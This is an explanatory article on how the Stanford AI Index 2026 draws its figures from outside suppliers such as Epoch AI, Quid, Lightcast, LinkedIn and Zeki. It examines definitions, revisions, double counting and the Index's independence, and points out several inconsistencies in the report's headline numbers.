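# How the Stanford AI Index Compiles Its Figures from Outside Data

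## What the AI Index is and who supplies its data

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Each edition covers research, model performance, investment, jobs, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The 2026 edition, the ninth, has more than 400 pages and mostly describes 2025. Journalists and officials tend to encounter the report through a few headline figures: investors put $285.9 billion of private money into US AI companies in 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations use AI, and the United States produced 59 notable AI models while China produced 35. Outside organisations collected the data behind all of these. The investment total comes from the data company Quid, the adoption rate from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and the model counts from a list kept by the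 research group Epoch AI. Anyone relying on an AI Index figure therefore needs to know who produced it and what, if anything, Stanford did to it afterwards.

The Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project in which a standing committee of experts assesses the field every five years and which Stanford HAI now administers. The first edition appeared in 2017, two years before Stanford founded HAI. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, was the Index's founding director. The Index had adopted its present way of working by the fourth edition, Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). Contributors of data or analysis to that edition included the publisher Elsevier, Microsoft Academic Graph, LinkedIn, NetBase Quid and the job-postings firm Burning Glass Technologies, and readers could download the data behind the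 charts.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists seven people on the team that writes it: an editor-in-chief (Sha Sajadieh), a research manager (Loredana Fattorini), three affiliated researchers and two students. A team this small can't read the world's job advertisements or track every funding round, which largely explains the reliance on outside data. The team used ChatGPT and Claude to help copy-edit the drafts. A steering committee of 18 leads the project, and the recommended citation names its members as authors alongside the staff. In April 2026 its co-chairs were Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International.

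Stanford HAI reports on its *AI Index* page that the Index has hundreds of academic citations, coverage in the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Guardian, and references by senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. These are Stanford's own claims, but at least the press use is easy to see. The Associated Press, for instance, cited the Index in September 2026 on China's progress against the United States.

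### Three routes into the report

For some figures, a data partner (an outside organisation that gives the Index data or completed analysis) analyses its own records and hands over the results. Lightcast, for example, collects online job advertisements and searches them for skills on a list it maintains, and the Index team charts the results. LinkedIn, Quid, GitHub and the talent-data company Zeki also do their own analysis. These figures use the partner's definitions, and the partner usually describes the method too. Staff at Lightcast, LinkedIn and Quid prepared their own entries in the appendix, and the wording is sometimes promotional, as when Quid's entry credits the company with "best-in-class AI and NLP".

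For other figures, such as patent counts, the Index team does the counting itself from an outside database. The team takes records from PATSTAT Global, a database of the European Patent Office, and machine-translates titles and abstracts that are not in English. It then picks out AI patents by keyword and classification code, and groups related filings so that each invention counts once. Stanford therefore decides what counts as "AI" in these figures. An outsider with access to the same database could repeat most of the work and dispute the choices, which is much harder to do with figures that a partner compiles.

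Finally, the Index reprints figures that others have already published. For example, the 2026 edition reports that 54% of people across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, a number from the polling company Ipsos. The Index team chose to include it and drew the chart, but played no part in writing the question or choosing the sample. The Index also reprints scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) from leaderboards, company papers, blog posts and product releases. Stanford HAI states that it assumes the scores companies report are accurate.

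The Index team sometimes combines outside data with its own calculations. It used a published calculator to estimate the carbon emissions from training 52 models, taking the hardware and training times from Epoch AI or the developers' papers. It also entered an older chip, Nvidia's A100, in place of newer ones such as the H100. Errors in an estimate like this can come from the developer, Epoch AI or Stanford.

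The main sources of the 2026 edition sort roughly as follows.

| Organisation | Kind of body | What it supplies | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit research group | List of notable models, with estimates of training compute | Index counts from Epoch AI's list |
| GitHub | Software-hosting company, owned by Microsoft | Public AI software projects | Partner-run |
| Lightcast | Labour-market data company | AI job postings | Partner-run |
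| LinkedIn | Professional network, owned by Microsoft | AI skills, hiring, migration | Partner-run |
| Quid | Data analytics company | Corporate and private investment | Partner-run |
| Zeki | Talent-data company | AI researchers and developers by country | Partner-run |
| McKinsey | Consultancy | Survey of AI use in organisations | Reprinted |
| OpenAlex | Open database of research | Publications | Index-computed |
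| European Patent Office | Intergovernmental body | Patent records | Index-computed |
| International Federation of Robotics | Industry federation | Robot installations | Reprinted |
| Ipsos, Pew Research Center | Polling company; nonprofit research centre | Public opinion | Reprinted |
| AI developers, leaderboards | Mostly companies and academic groups | Benchmark scores | Reprinted |

Epoch AI fits the scheme least well because it decides which models are on the list before the Index team counts them by country and sector. That choice affects the total more than anything done later.

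Lists of partners differ between websites, so the safest one to use is in the report's own acknowledgements, where Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey. The list omits Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose publication data earlier editions used. Unofficial summaries are fine for orientation but shouldn't be used to settle who supplied what. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* names fourteen data partners, also without CSET, and lists Quid as a funder instead. A companion page, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), describes the data partners as essentially the same as in 2025. It also lists the foundation Schmidt Sciences as a collaborator on the medicine chapter, whereas Stanford credits it with the science chapter.

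### Tracing a figure

The AI Index credits the United States with 59 notable models. The source line under the chart reads "Epoch AI, 2026", next to a credit to the Index for the chart itself. A footnote gives the date on which the team copied Epoch AI's changing database. According to the same footnote, yearly totals may not match last year's edition because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. Under the rule in another footnote, a model belongs to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with American and Chinese authors counts once for each country. The appendix describes methods chapter by chapter but has no separate entry for Epoch AI, so a reader who wants to know how Epoch AI estimates training compute has to follow a link to its own documentation. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the edition's web page, links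 to a public Google Drive folder with the data and images for the charts.

The snapshot date of 22 April 2026 appears to be nine days after the report's release. A 15 April story in The Hill, quoted on Stanford HAI's press coverage page, says Stanford released the report that Monday, the 13th. The date could be a misprint, but the PDF's recommended citation contains an identifier from June 2026, so Stanford has most likely replaced the file since the launch. Two people who downloaded "the 2026 report" in different months may well have different model counts, so it's worth recording the download date along with the number.

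A source line also names only the last supplier of the data. Quid builds its company data from two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, and a gap in either can carry over into an investment total credited to Quid. Another chart shows five models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that developers use as a test. Its source line names Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and Ai2, the nonprofit that built one of the five. Presumably Ai2 supplied the score for its own model, in which case the chart compares a developer's own result with results measured by an outside tester, and the source line is the only hint of the difference.

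The public folder is most useful for checking figures that Stanford computed or copied from open data, and less useful for figures that its partners computed. For example, LinkedIn releases only aggregates to protect its members' privacy, so readers can redraw a LinkedIn chart but can't check the counts behind it. The report's licence lets anyone reproduce the report with credit but not distribute altered versions.

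### Independence

Stanford HAI calls the Index "an independent initiative" and treats independence as a large part of its value, because organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about AI. But several of the Index's suppliers, supporters and committee members also have such a stake.

Stanford shows the Index's supporting partners as logos, without giving sums or terms. According to Business Data Solutions, they are Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the IT services company Infosys, and Quid. The same publisher's slip over Schmidt Sciences is a reason for some caution, but if this list is right, Quid both supports the report and produces its investment figures. AI companies have supported the Index since at least 2020, when a footnote in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) thanked its sponsors: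 McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PwC. Clark was then at OpenAI, and the committee list in the 2021 edition places Shoham at AI21 Labs and James Manyika at the McKinsey Global Institute, so three of the six sponsors had a colleague helping to steer the report.

Five of the 18 members of the April 2026 committee had company affiliations: Clark (by then at Anthropic), Manyika (by then at Google), Shoham (still at AI21 Labs), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*, an undated page that looks newer than the report, lists Clark as emeritus and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce Research, as co-chair with Gil. Savarese is also a director of the company Sea, whose biography of him says he leads Salesforce's AI research and various AI-related investments. That would mean an executive who leads AI investments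 is helping to lead a report that measures AI investment. The Stanford page omits the company posts of Niebles, Lyons and Shoham. They may have left those jobs, but the report is a better starting point for checking conflicts of interest.

The Index also reports on these companies. In the 2026 edition's chart of notable models by organisation, OpenAI ranks first with 20 and Google second with 14. The Index has a similar but milder closeness to some of the academic research it cites. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson sits on the committee and is sole or first author of four works in the economy chapter's references, including a paper on the value of generative AI to consumers and another on AI's effect on employment. Both subjects appear in the edition's top takeaways.

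Part of Stanford's answer is that the committee is meant to be mixed. Of the six new members Stanford HAI (2026) announced in January, four were university professors, one came from the Brookings Institution, and one was an emeritus professor with a post at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Stanford can also point to the footnotes, appendix and data folder, which let outsiders catch at least some errors. Perhaps the best evidence in its favour is that the report publishes findings unwelcome to its supporters. The 2026 edition names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models, and describes public reporting on safety and responsibility tests as "spotty".

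It seems unlikely that a supporter could get a number changed to suit it, and for many of the counts it would have to go through a separate organisation to do so. It is harder to rule out influence over what the team measures and whose claims it accepts. The co-chairs write in their opening message that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, yet the team accepts developers' scores as accurate in the benchmark chapter. The reason could easily be limited staff time, but the companies benefit either way. Publishing the amounts supporters give and a rule on when committee members must step aside would help to settle the question. The introduction to the 2026 report, which lists the partners and committee, includes neither.

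People close to the Index have worried more about definitions than about money. Mishra and colleagues wrote up a workshop that the Index held in October 2019 for more than 150 experts, and the first of the six problems they identified was how to define AI. Participants could not agree on who is an AI practitioner, which skills the work requires, or whether an AI company is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. One speaker, Rachel Thomas, warned that metrics drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Mishra and colleagues hoped that a widely accepted definition would let organisations combine their data. The 2026 edition does not use one. Quid's search terms determine what counts as an AI company, Lightcast's skill list determines what counts as an AI job, and LinkedIn and Zeki have different tests for who counts as AI talent.

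## Counting AI models, publications and software projects

For AI models, the definition that matters is Epoch AI's. Epoch AI records any model with a learning component that someone has actually trained and reliably documented, and by June 2026 it had 3,545 of them. The Index team counts only the ones that Epoch AI has marked as notable. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of its documentation, a model has to meet just one of these conditions:

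- more than 5,000 citations;
- training compute that cost over $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- a decision by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as those that meet the other conditions.

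Some of these leave a lot of room for judgement. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, so some fairly obscure tests qualify. When a developer releases a family of related models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, but it can list others that are notable in their own right. A company's total may therefore depend partly on how it groups its releases.

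New models rarely qualify through citations, because 5,000 citations usually take years to build up. Most have to qualify through cost, users or performance, and universities can seldom compete on cost or users. This affects the headline finding that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025 (93 of 102, with two from academia alone). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed no academic models for 2024. It cautioned in a footnote that Epoch AI had not identified any yet, since academic work takes longer to gain recognition. The count of two for 2025 may be too low for the same reason.

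### How the criteria move

The cost condition gets stricter as the most expensive models get more expensive. While the record cost is below $100 million, 1% of it is less than $1 million, so the fixed $1 million bar applies. If the record rises to $500 million, the bar becomes $5 million, and a model that cost $3 million no longer qualifies on cost. It could still qualify in another way, but Epoch AI notes in its forecasts of model numbers that models with less compute become less likely to meet the criteria as the frontier advances. The number of notable models could therefore stay flat while the number of million-dollar models rises steeply.

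Epoch AI has also raised its citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000, apparently without announcing it. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecasting paper from April 2025, both give 1,000, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, gives 5,000. The change probably came between April and December 2025, though either paper could have relied on an out-of-date page. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, the last from July 2025, and none of them mentions citations. The public FAQ on Epoch AI's website still gave 1,000 in July 2026.

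The Index's yearly totals fit this timing. The table below compares the 2025 edition with both the April release of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the file that later replaced it.

| Year of model release | 2025 edition (data from 17 March 2025) | 2026 edition, April version (12 February 2026) | 2026 edition, later version (22 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
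| 2017 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 | 102 |

Stanford HAI attributes differences between editions to Epoch AI's continual additions, but additions can't explain why every total from 2016 to 2020 went down. A higher citation bar could. Papers from those years have had time to collect between 1,000 and 5,000 citations, and a model in that range would lose its notable status unless it met another condition. (Epoch AI may also have removed duplicates or corrected release dates, so this is a likely explanation and not a certain one.)

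### Did developers release fewer notable models in 2025?

The totals for recent years went up, mainly because Epoch AI takes time to find models. It runs an automated web search every week, and its staff add other models by hand. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. It updates the data file in *Data on AI Models* (2025) daily, so any published count depends on the snapshot date.

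Suppose developers release 100 notable models every year, and Epoch AI has found 70 of them by the following spring and 95 a year after that. Each edition of the Index will report about 95 for the older year and 70 for the newer one. Readers will see a 26% fall in every edition, even though the number of releases has stayed the same.

Something similar happened in the 2025 edition, where Stanford HAI reported 61 models for 2024 and 105 for 2023, a fall of 42%. It suggested that larger training runs and the growing complexity of the technology might explain the fall. A year later, the totals for the same two years were 98 and 119, a fall of 18%, and the gap between them had shrunk by more than half. Raising the citation threshold can only have removed models, so it doesn't explain the higher totals.

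Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), a chart made from the same source, carried a warning in September 2025 that the 2025 figure was incomplete. The year still had four months left, but the figure would still have been incomplete the following spring. The Index would benefit from a similar warning beside its newest total.

In the 2026 edition Stanford HAI again wrote that developers had released fewer notable models than the year before, and that releases had declined in all major geographic areas. In the April version the total was 95, down from 98 the year before. In the later version it is 102, which is an increase. When the team replaced the file, it updated the national figures (the United States went from 50 to 59, China from 30 to 35 and South Korea from 5 to 8) and corrected an unrelated estimate of water use, but it left both statements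 about a decline in place.

The 98 comes from the labels on two charts that sort models by how openly developers released them and their training code. Stanford HAI cautions that totals in these charts may not fully match others in the chapter, because Epoch AI hasn't categorised every model by access type. For 2025, however, these charts and the separate chart of models by sector all add up to 102. The 98 is therefore probably right, and Stanford's latest numbers no longer show an overall decline. Readers can check this against the chart data in the report's public folder before relying on it.

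The claim about individual areas also looks doubtful. For both the United States and China to have declined, their 2024 totals would have to be at least 60 and 36 out of 98 models. The 2025 edition listed 40 and 15. Revisions that large are possible, but they would leave almost no models for the rest of the world unless many had both American and Chinese authors.

I suggest that readers who need a trend compare years that have had at least one full year of revisions, using figures from the same version of the report.

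### Multiple counting

The later version credits 59 models to the United States, 35 to China, 8 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These add up to 107, five more than the 102 models on the list, because models with authors in more than one country are credited to each. At least one author was at a US institution for 58% of notable models (59 of 102). Dividing 59 by 107 gives 55%, which is the US share of country credits, not of models. Adding the US and Chinese figures would count any joint model twice.

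The April version had the opposite problem. Its country figures sum to only 89 for 95 models, so at least six models had no country on the chart. Between the two versions, the number of models rose by seven and the number of country credits by 18. The US figure rose by nine, from 50 to 59. Unless Epoch AI also removed some models, at least two of those nine must already have been on the February list without a US label. Most likely, Epoch AI had filled in missing affiliations in the meantime, and part of the US increase came from better record-keeping rather than newly discovered models.

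### Publications

For publications, the Index team starts with the OpenAlex database, which has more than 260 million records. It keeps the English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science and runs a program called the CSO Classifier on their titles and abstracts. The program uses the Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchical list of about 15,000 research topics, of which 2,369 concern AI. It looks first for direct mentions of a topic, then for words with related meanings. Finally, it discards topics that don't fit and adds broader categories.

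The team next matches the papers to DBLP, a curated computer science bibliography, to identify which appeared in journals and which at conferences. It matches by digital identifier where possible, and otherwise by title and year. It then counts each paper once for every country in its authors' affiliations and assigns it to the year of its most recent version. A 2023 preprint that a journal publishes in 2024 therefore counts toward 2024.

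The restriction to computer science leaves out a good deal of applied work. Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that it probably undercounts AI research in fields such as the social sciences. The 2026 edition uses a version of the topic list that added over 150 AI topics, which may bring in papers that an older list would have missed.

Stanford switched to OpenAlex in the 2025 edition. Before that it relied on outside providers, including Georgetown's CSET, which used different data and different ways of identifying AI papers. The footnote announcing the switch gives no reason for it, but the team now controls the classification and outsiders can repeat it, which is a clear advantage. Stanford HAI describes the resulting differences as slight, but totals in earlier editions still belong to a separate series. The two editions since the switch compare as follows.

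| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year covered | 2023 | 2024 |
| AI publications in computer science | 242,740 | about 257,890 |
| Share of all computer science publications | 41.8% | 40.9% |
| Country unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| China, leaving out unknowns | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| United States, leaving out unknowns | 11.6% | 12.0% |

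The overall total seems fairly stable from one edition to the next. Stanford HAI reports growth of 6.3% in 2024, which implies a 2023 total almost identical to the one it published a year earlier. The team also handles late data better for publications than for models. It leaves out the newest year because a year's publication records can take until the middle of the next year to arrive.

The country shares are much less reliable. Papers with no known country nearly doubled as a share of the total, probably because of changes in OpenAlex's records, which lowered every country's share. China's printed share fell by more than five percentage points in a year, but without these papers its share is the same in both editions, and the US share rises slightly. This recalculation assumes that papers with missing affiliations come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which may not be true,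 but the printed shares are worse for comparing years.

Some percentages also changed meaning between editions. Machine learning made up 75.7% of AI publications in the 2025 edition and 37% in the 2026 edition, although the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. The classifier can give one paper several topics. In 2025 the team divided by the number of papers, and in 2026 it evidently divided by the sum of the topic counts on the chart, which reproduces the 37% exactly. At least one figure in the April text is also inconsistent with the chart. The text puts journals at 62.8% of AI publications in 2024, while the chart has 124,000 journal papers out of roughly 258,000, or 48%.

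The science chapter of the 2026 edition has a separate count of AI research in the natural sciences. The team searched Web of Science, a subscription database, on 20 March 2026. The search covered only articles in selected subjects, and matched terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" or "generative AI". The team did not use a classifier to check whether each paper was about AI, and in neuroscience, for instance, "neural network" can also mean a network of living neurons. Some papers could be in both counts and others in neither, so adding the two would not give a total for AI research.

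### Software and patents

GitHub supplies the count of public AI software projects, which was about 5.6 million in 2025. It finds them by topic labels and keywords, and also includes any project that depends on one of seven software libraries. Most of these, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, are machine learning tools. But one is SciPy, a general-purpose library for scientific computing, so a program that fits curves to laboratory data could count as an AI project. The total also includes many personal experiments. Only 206,880 projects, under 4%, had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks or likes), and that smaller group is a better guide to software that other people have noticed.

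GitHub places most projects by their owners' IP addresses, using the most common location over the year. For the 2026 edition, it switched to the location in owners' profiles for China and Hong Kong, where many developers use virtual private networks that make them appear to be elsewhere. China's 11% share of projects with at least ten stars is therefore not comparable with figures in earlier editions. The figure also leaves out projects on Chinese platforms such as Gitee and GitCode, so Stanford HAI considers it a likely underestimate.

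The Index assigns each patented invention to the country whose office first granted a patent on it, regardless of the inventor's nationality. If a South Korean company gets its first patent on an invention from the US office, the Index counts the invention as American. Because the Index counts each invention only once, countries whose offices grant patents quickly will tend to get credit for more of the inventions that companies patent in several countries.

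China's 74.2% of the 131,121 AI patents granted in 2024 is thus the share that its patent office was the first to grant, which can include foreign companies' inventions. The per-person rankings have the same limitation, and a small country can also rank high with few patents. Luxembourg comes second with 12.3 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, but its population is under 700,000, so that is only about 80 patents. South Korea is first with 14.3, which Stanford HAI presents as a sign of "innovation density". The team would need to count patents by where the inventors live to support that description.

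## Counting investment, job postings and skilled workers

Quid holds profiles of more than eight million public and private companies. To compile the investment totals, it searches their business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". A company that uses one of these terms can count as an AI company, and Quid then adds up the deals on record for it. Quid uses Capital IQ as its default outside database and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which helps it catch early-stage startups.

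The company must also have raised more than $1.5 million in total, so a $200,000 round counts if the company raised enough in other rounds. Stanford HAI gives the starting year for this total as 2013 in the economy chapter and 2015 in the appendix. The chapter also describes the threshold as applying only to the private investment figures. But the private part of the corporate total is the same $344.66 billion, so either Quid applied the threshold to both or the companies below it raised too little to change the figure.

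| Type of deal | What happens | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | The company sells new shares or debt to selected investors | $344.7 billion |
| Mergers and acquisitions | A buyer takes over more than half of the existing ownership | $214.4 billion |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | A buyer takes less than half of the existing ownership, or the company sells shares to the public | $22.6 billion |
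| Corporate investment | All of the above | $581.7 billion |

The gap between $582 billion and $345 billion therefore consists mostly of acquisitions. A private investment gives the company new money, while an acquisition pays its existing owners and may give the company nothing. If investors put $100 million into a startup and a larger company buys it for $1 billion later that year, corporate investment goes up by $1.1 billion, although the startup had only $100 million to spend. Private investment is the better guide to how much money AI companies have to spend, though some of it is debt they will have to repay.

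The United States received $285.9 billion of the private total (83%) and China $12.4 billion, which is the basis for the headline that US investment was 23 times China's. The ratio was about 12 in 2024, calculated from the growth rates in the same chapter, and is below 6 for the whole period since 2013. A few very large deals can change it substantially. Quid recorded 28 deals above $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's $40 billion round, if Quid counted it in full, was more than three times the Chinese total.

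### What the investment totals miss and sweep in

Investors did not disclose the amount for 324 of the 5,505 private deals in 2025. Quid evidently leaves these deals out of its investment total, since its average deal size of $66.5 million equals that total divided by the other 5,181 deals. The omission is probably minor, because about 86% of the disclosed deals were under $50 million, and even at $50 million each the undisclosed ones would add only $16 billion, or less than 5%, to the total. Deals missing from both Capital IQ and Crunchbase are a bigger unknown.

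Chinese state money is a more serious gap. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn returns and pursue its strategic priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $132 billion of private investment that Quid found in China between 2013 and 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may overlap, since the appendix lists stakes held by governments among Quid's investment data. But even if Quid missed the whole $184 billion and it were added to China's total, the US total since 2013 would still be 2.4 times as large. So the American lead looks solid, but "23 times" is a poor measure of its size.

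Quid counts deals, so its totals also leave out what companies spend on their own data centres. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending alone at more than $150 billion in 2025. That looks high and is worth checking against the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, before reusing it. Adding such spending to Quid's totals would count some money twice, because AI companies use some of the money they raise to rent capacity in those data centres.

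Some arrangements fit none of Quid's categories. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from the coding startup Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology. The deal had much of the effect of an acquisition, but Google didn't buy a stake. The chapter's timeline also includes promises of future spending that aren't part of the $582 billion, such as the plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in the Stargate data centres by 2029.

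But Quid also counts all of a company's funding, however small a part AI plays in its business, which can raise the total. The 2025 total includes $14.6 billion for companies in the "Internet of things" (devices connected to the internet), $10.6 billion for pharmaceutical companies and $3.1 billion for quantum computing. Some of these companies may work almost entirely on AI, while others may only mention it on their websites. A company that starts describing itself as an AI business could also add its earlier funding to the totals for past years. The category closest to AI, which combines infrastructure, models, research and governance, received $143.2 billion, so a strict definition might give a total less than half the published one.

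Other compilers' totals will differ for similar reasons. A count of venture capital, for instance, would leave out acquisitions and probably much of the debt. It makes sense to compare definitions before treating a gap between two totals as a mistake.

### Job postings

Lightcast collects advertisements from over 51,000 job sites, removes duplicates and extracts the skills each one mentions. Its general list has more than 33,000 skills, and its staff have marked over 300 of them as AI skills, grouped into ten clusters. An advertisement counts as an AI job posting if it mentions at least one AI skill. In 2025, 2.56% of US postings qualified, or roughly 995,000, judging by California's count and its share of the national total.

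Several entries on the list have only a loose connection with AI. One is Apache Spark, a tool for processing large amounts of data that many companies use without any machine learning. Another is screen readers, which read web pages aloud for blind people, so an advertisement for a web developer who can build accessible sites might count as an AI job. The list also includes "sorting algorithms", "servomotor", "interactive kiosk" and Robot Framework, a tool for testing software. Microsoft Copilot, also on the list, is an AI product, but most people reading about AI jobs wouldn't think of an office manager who uses it to draft emails.

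These entries probably distort the total less than one might expect. About two-thirds of US AI postings match the "Artificial intelligence" cluster, which contains that term and closely related ones. "Screen reader" is in the natural language processing cluster, which appears in only 0.22% of all US postings, and many of those must also mention other AI skills. Apache Spark could distort the total more, because it is in the machine learning cluster, which appears in 0.99% of all US postings.

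The term "artificial intelligence" may cause more errors than any of the odd entries. A posting for a receptionist might count as a match if the employer describes itself as "a leader in artificial intelligence", depending on how well Lightcast's software separates skills from the rest of the text. The appendix gives no error rate. The figure is best read as a measure of how often employers mention AI when hiring, which is related to demand for AI specialists but much broader.

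#### Changes to the list

For the 2026 edition, Lightcast added 24 skills and a tenth cluster, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The cluster also includes skills that were already on the list, such as "chatbot". Lightcast appears to have applied the new list to earlier years as well, since the edition includes 2024 counts for terms such as "agentic AI". Years within one edition are therefore reasonably comparable, but the 2024 share in the 2025 edition and the 2025 share in the 2026 edition are based on different lists. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that historical counts may differ from those it published before.

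The new cluster can't explain most of the recent growth. It appears in 0.23% of US postings, so removing it would lower the US share from 2.56% to no less than 2.33%. According to Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index*, an article on a website for job applicants, the US share rose by 55% in a year, which implies about 1.65% for 2024. If that figure is right, the cluster accounts for at most about a quarter of the increase, and probably less, because many of its postings would have qualified through older skills.

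Stanford HAI writes that mentions of generative AI skills grew by 111% while their share of AI job postings fell by 5%. The underlying chart gives the term "generative artificial intelligence" a share of 63% in 2025, but the term appeared in 138,188 advertisements, about 14% of all AI postings. The ten percentages on the chart add up to 99%, so they evidently show each skill's share of mentions within the generative AI cluster rather than its share of AI postings. Among all AI postings, the term almost certainly became more common.

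Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary on the company's website, contains a similar mistake. It reports that ChatGPT, conversational AI and chatbots "all saw a decrease" between 2024 and 2025, but advertisements mentioning chatbots nearly doubled, from 2,316 to 4,596, and those mentioning conversational AI rose by 28%. Both terms declined only relative to newer ones such as "agentic AI", as mentions of the whole cluster of terms roughly quadrupled.

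#### The 99% coverage claim

Lightcast says that its data represent over 99% of US labour demand. It bases this on its own comparison with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many vacancies they have. The appendix cites no independent test of the claim.

A close match between two totals doesn't prove that Lightcast captures nearly every job. One advertisement can cover several vacancies, and an employer can leave an advertisement up after filling the post. Having too many postings for software engineers could also offset having too few for restaurant staff. Lightcast acknowledges that it tends to miss jobs at small businesses and union hiring halls. Few of those jobs are likely to require AI skills, so missing them would inflate the AI share. If Lightcast covered 80% of demand and none of the missing jobs involved AI, the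 true US share would be about 2.0% instead of 2.56%.

The comparison also covers only the United States. Singapore leads the international ranking with 4.69%, followed by Hong Kong with 3.48%, but the appendix contains no similar check for either. In a country where employers advertise office jobs online and fill most others by word of mouth, the AI share of online postings would be high even if demand for AI skills were ordinary.

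### AI talent

LinkedIn's and Zeki's tests for AI talent pick out quite different groups of people.

| | LinkedIn | Zeki |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Members who list at least two AI engineering skills, or who have or once had an AI job | People with a record of contributing to AI research, data collections or new models |
| Main evidence | What members write on their profiles | Published work, plus career data from the open web and from vendors |
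| Pool | More than 1.3 billion members of all kinds | 658,000 people, 220,520 of them in the US |
| Mainland China | Not in the sample | Excluded |
| Women's share in the US | 34.3% | 27.7% |
| US net migration in 2025 | +1.22 per 10,000 members | +26 people a month, on average |

LinkedIn's group is much easier to join. Members can do so by adding "machine learning" and "deep learning" to their profiles, and nobody checks whether they know either. LinkedIn reports that the concentration of AI talent rose by at least 75% in every country in its sample between 2019 and 2025. Some of that rise must come from people learning the skills, and some from people listing skills they already had. Members also stay in the group when they change careers, and LinkedIn's "AI hiring rate" counts any new job they take, so a former data scientist who becomes a head teacher would raise it.

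Zeki's test is stricter, and it probably misses many engineers who build commercial systems without publishing anything. Its data also can't support two claims in Stanford HAI's research chapter. They can't establish that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, because they exclude China. Nor can they establish that Switzerland and Singapore lead the world in AI researchers and developers per person, only that they lead among the 21 countries Zeki covers.

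#### Is the United States still attracting AI talent?

The two companies' migration figures seem to conflict. LinkedIn's show a net gain for the United States in 2025. LinkedIn counts a move when a member changes the location on their profile, then subtracts departures from arrivals and divides the result by the number of members in the country. The main chart shows a gain of 1.22 per 10,000 members, while a chart of the trend since 2021 appears to end at 0.92. The appendix gives 1.07, but only as an example of how to read the measure. In another of the appendix's examples, AI hiring in the US outgrows overall hiring by 24.7%, but the chart shows about 9%, so it's safer to cite the charts.

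Stanford HAI concludes from Zeki's data that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Zeki's data also show a small net gain for the United States in 2025, because arrivals still outnumbered departures.

The two percentages imply an odd pattern in which the number fell by 45% over several years and then by 80% in one. If the 2017 figure is 100, an 89% fall leaves 11, and the figure before the final 80% fall must have been 55. About half of the total decline therefore comes from the newest year, for which the records are likely to be least complete.

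The percentages may describe net flow rather than arrivals. The chapter's mobility section gives only net flow, which for the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the percentages refer to net flow, it must have been about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, and both values would be consistent with the chart. "Moving to the United States" would then be the wrong description, because net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 870 leave in one year, and 950 arrive and 924 leave in the next, net flow falls 80%, from 130 to 26, while arrivals fall only 5%. Anyone quoting the 80% should first look for the 2017 and 2024 values in the report's public data folder.

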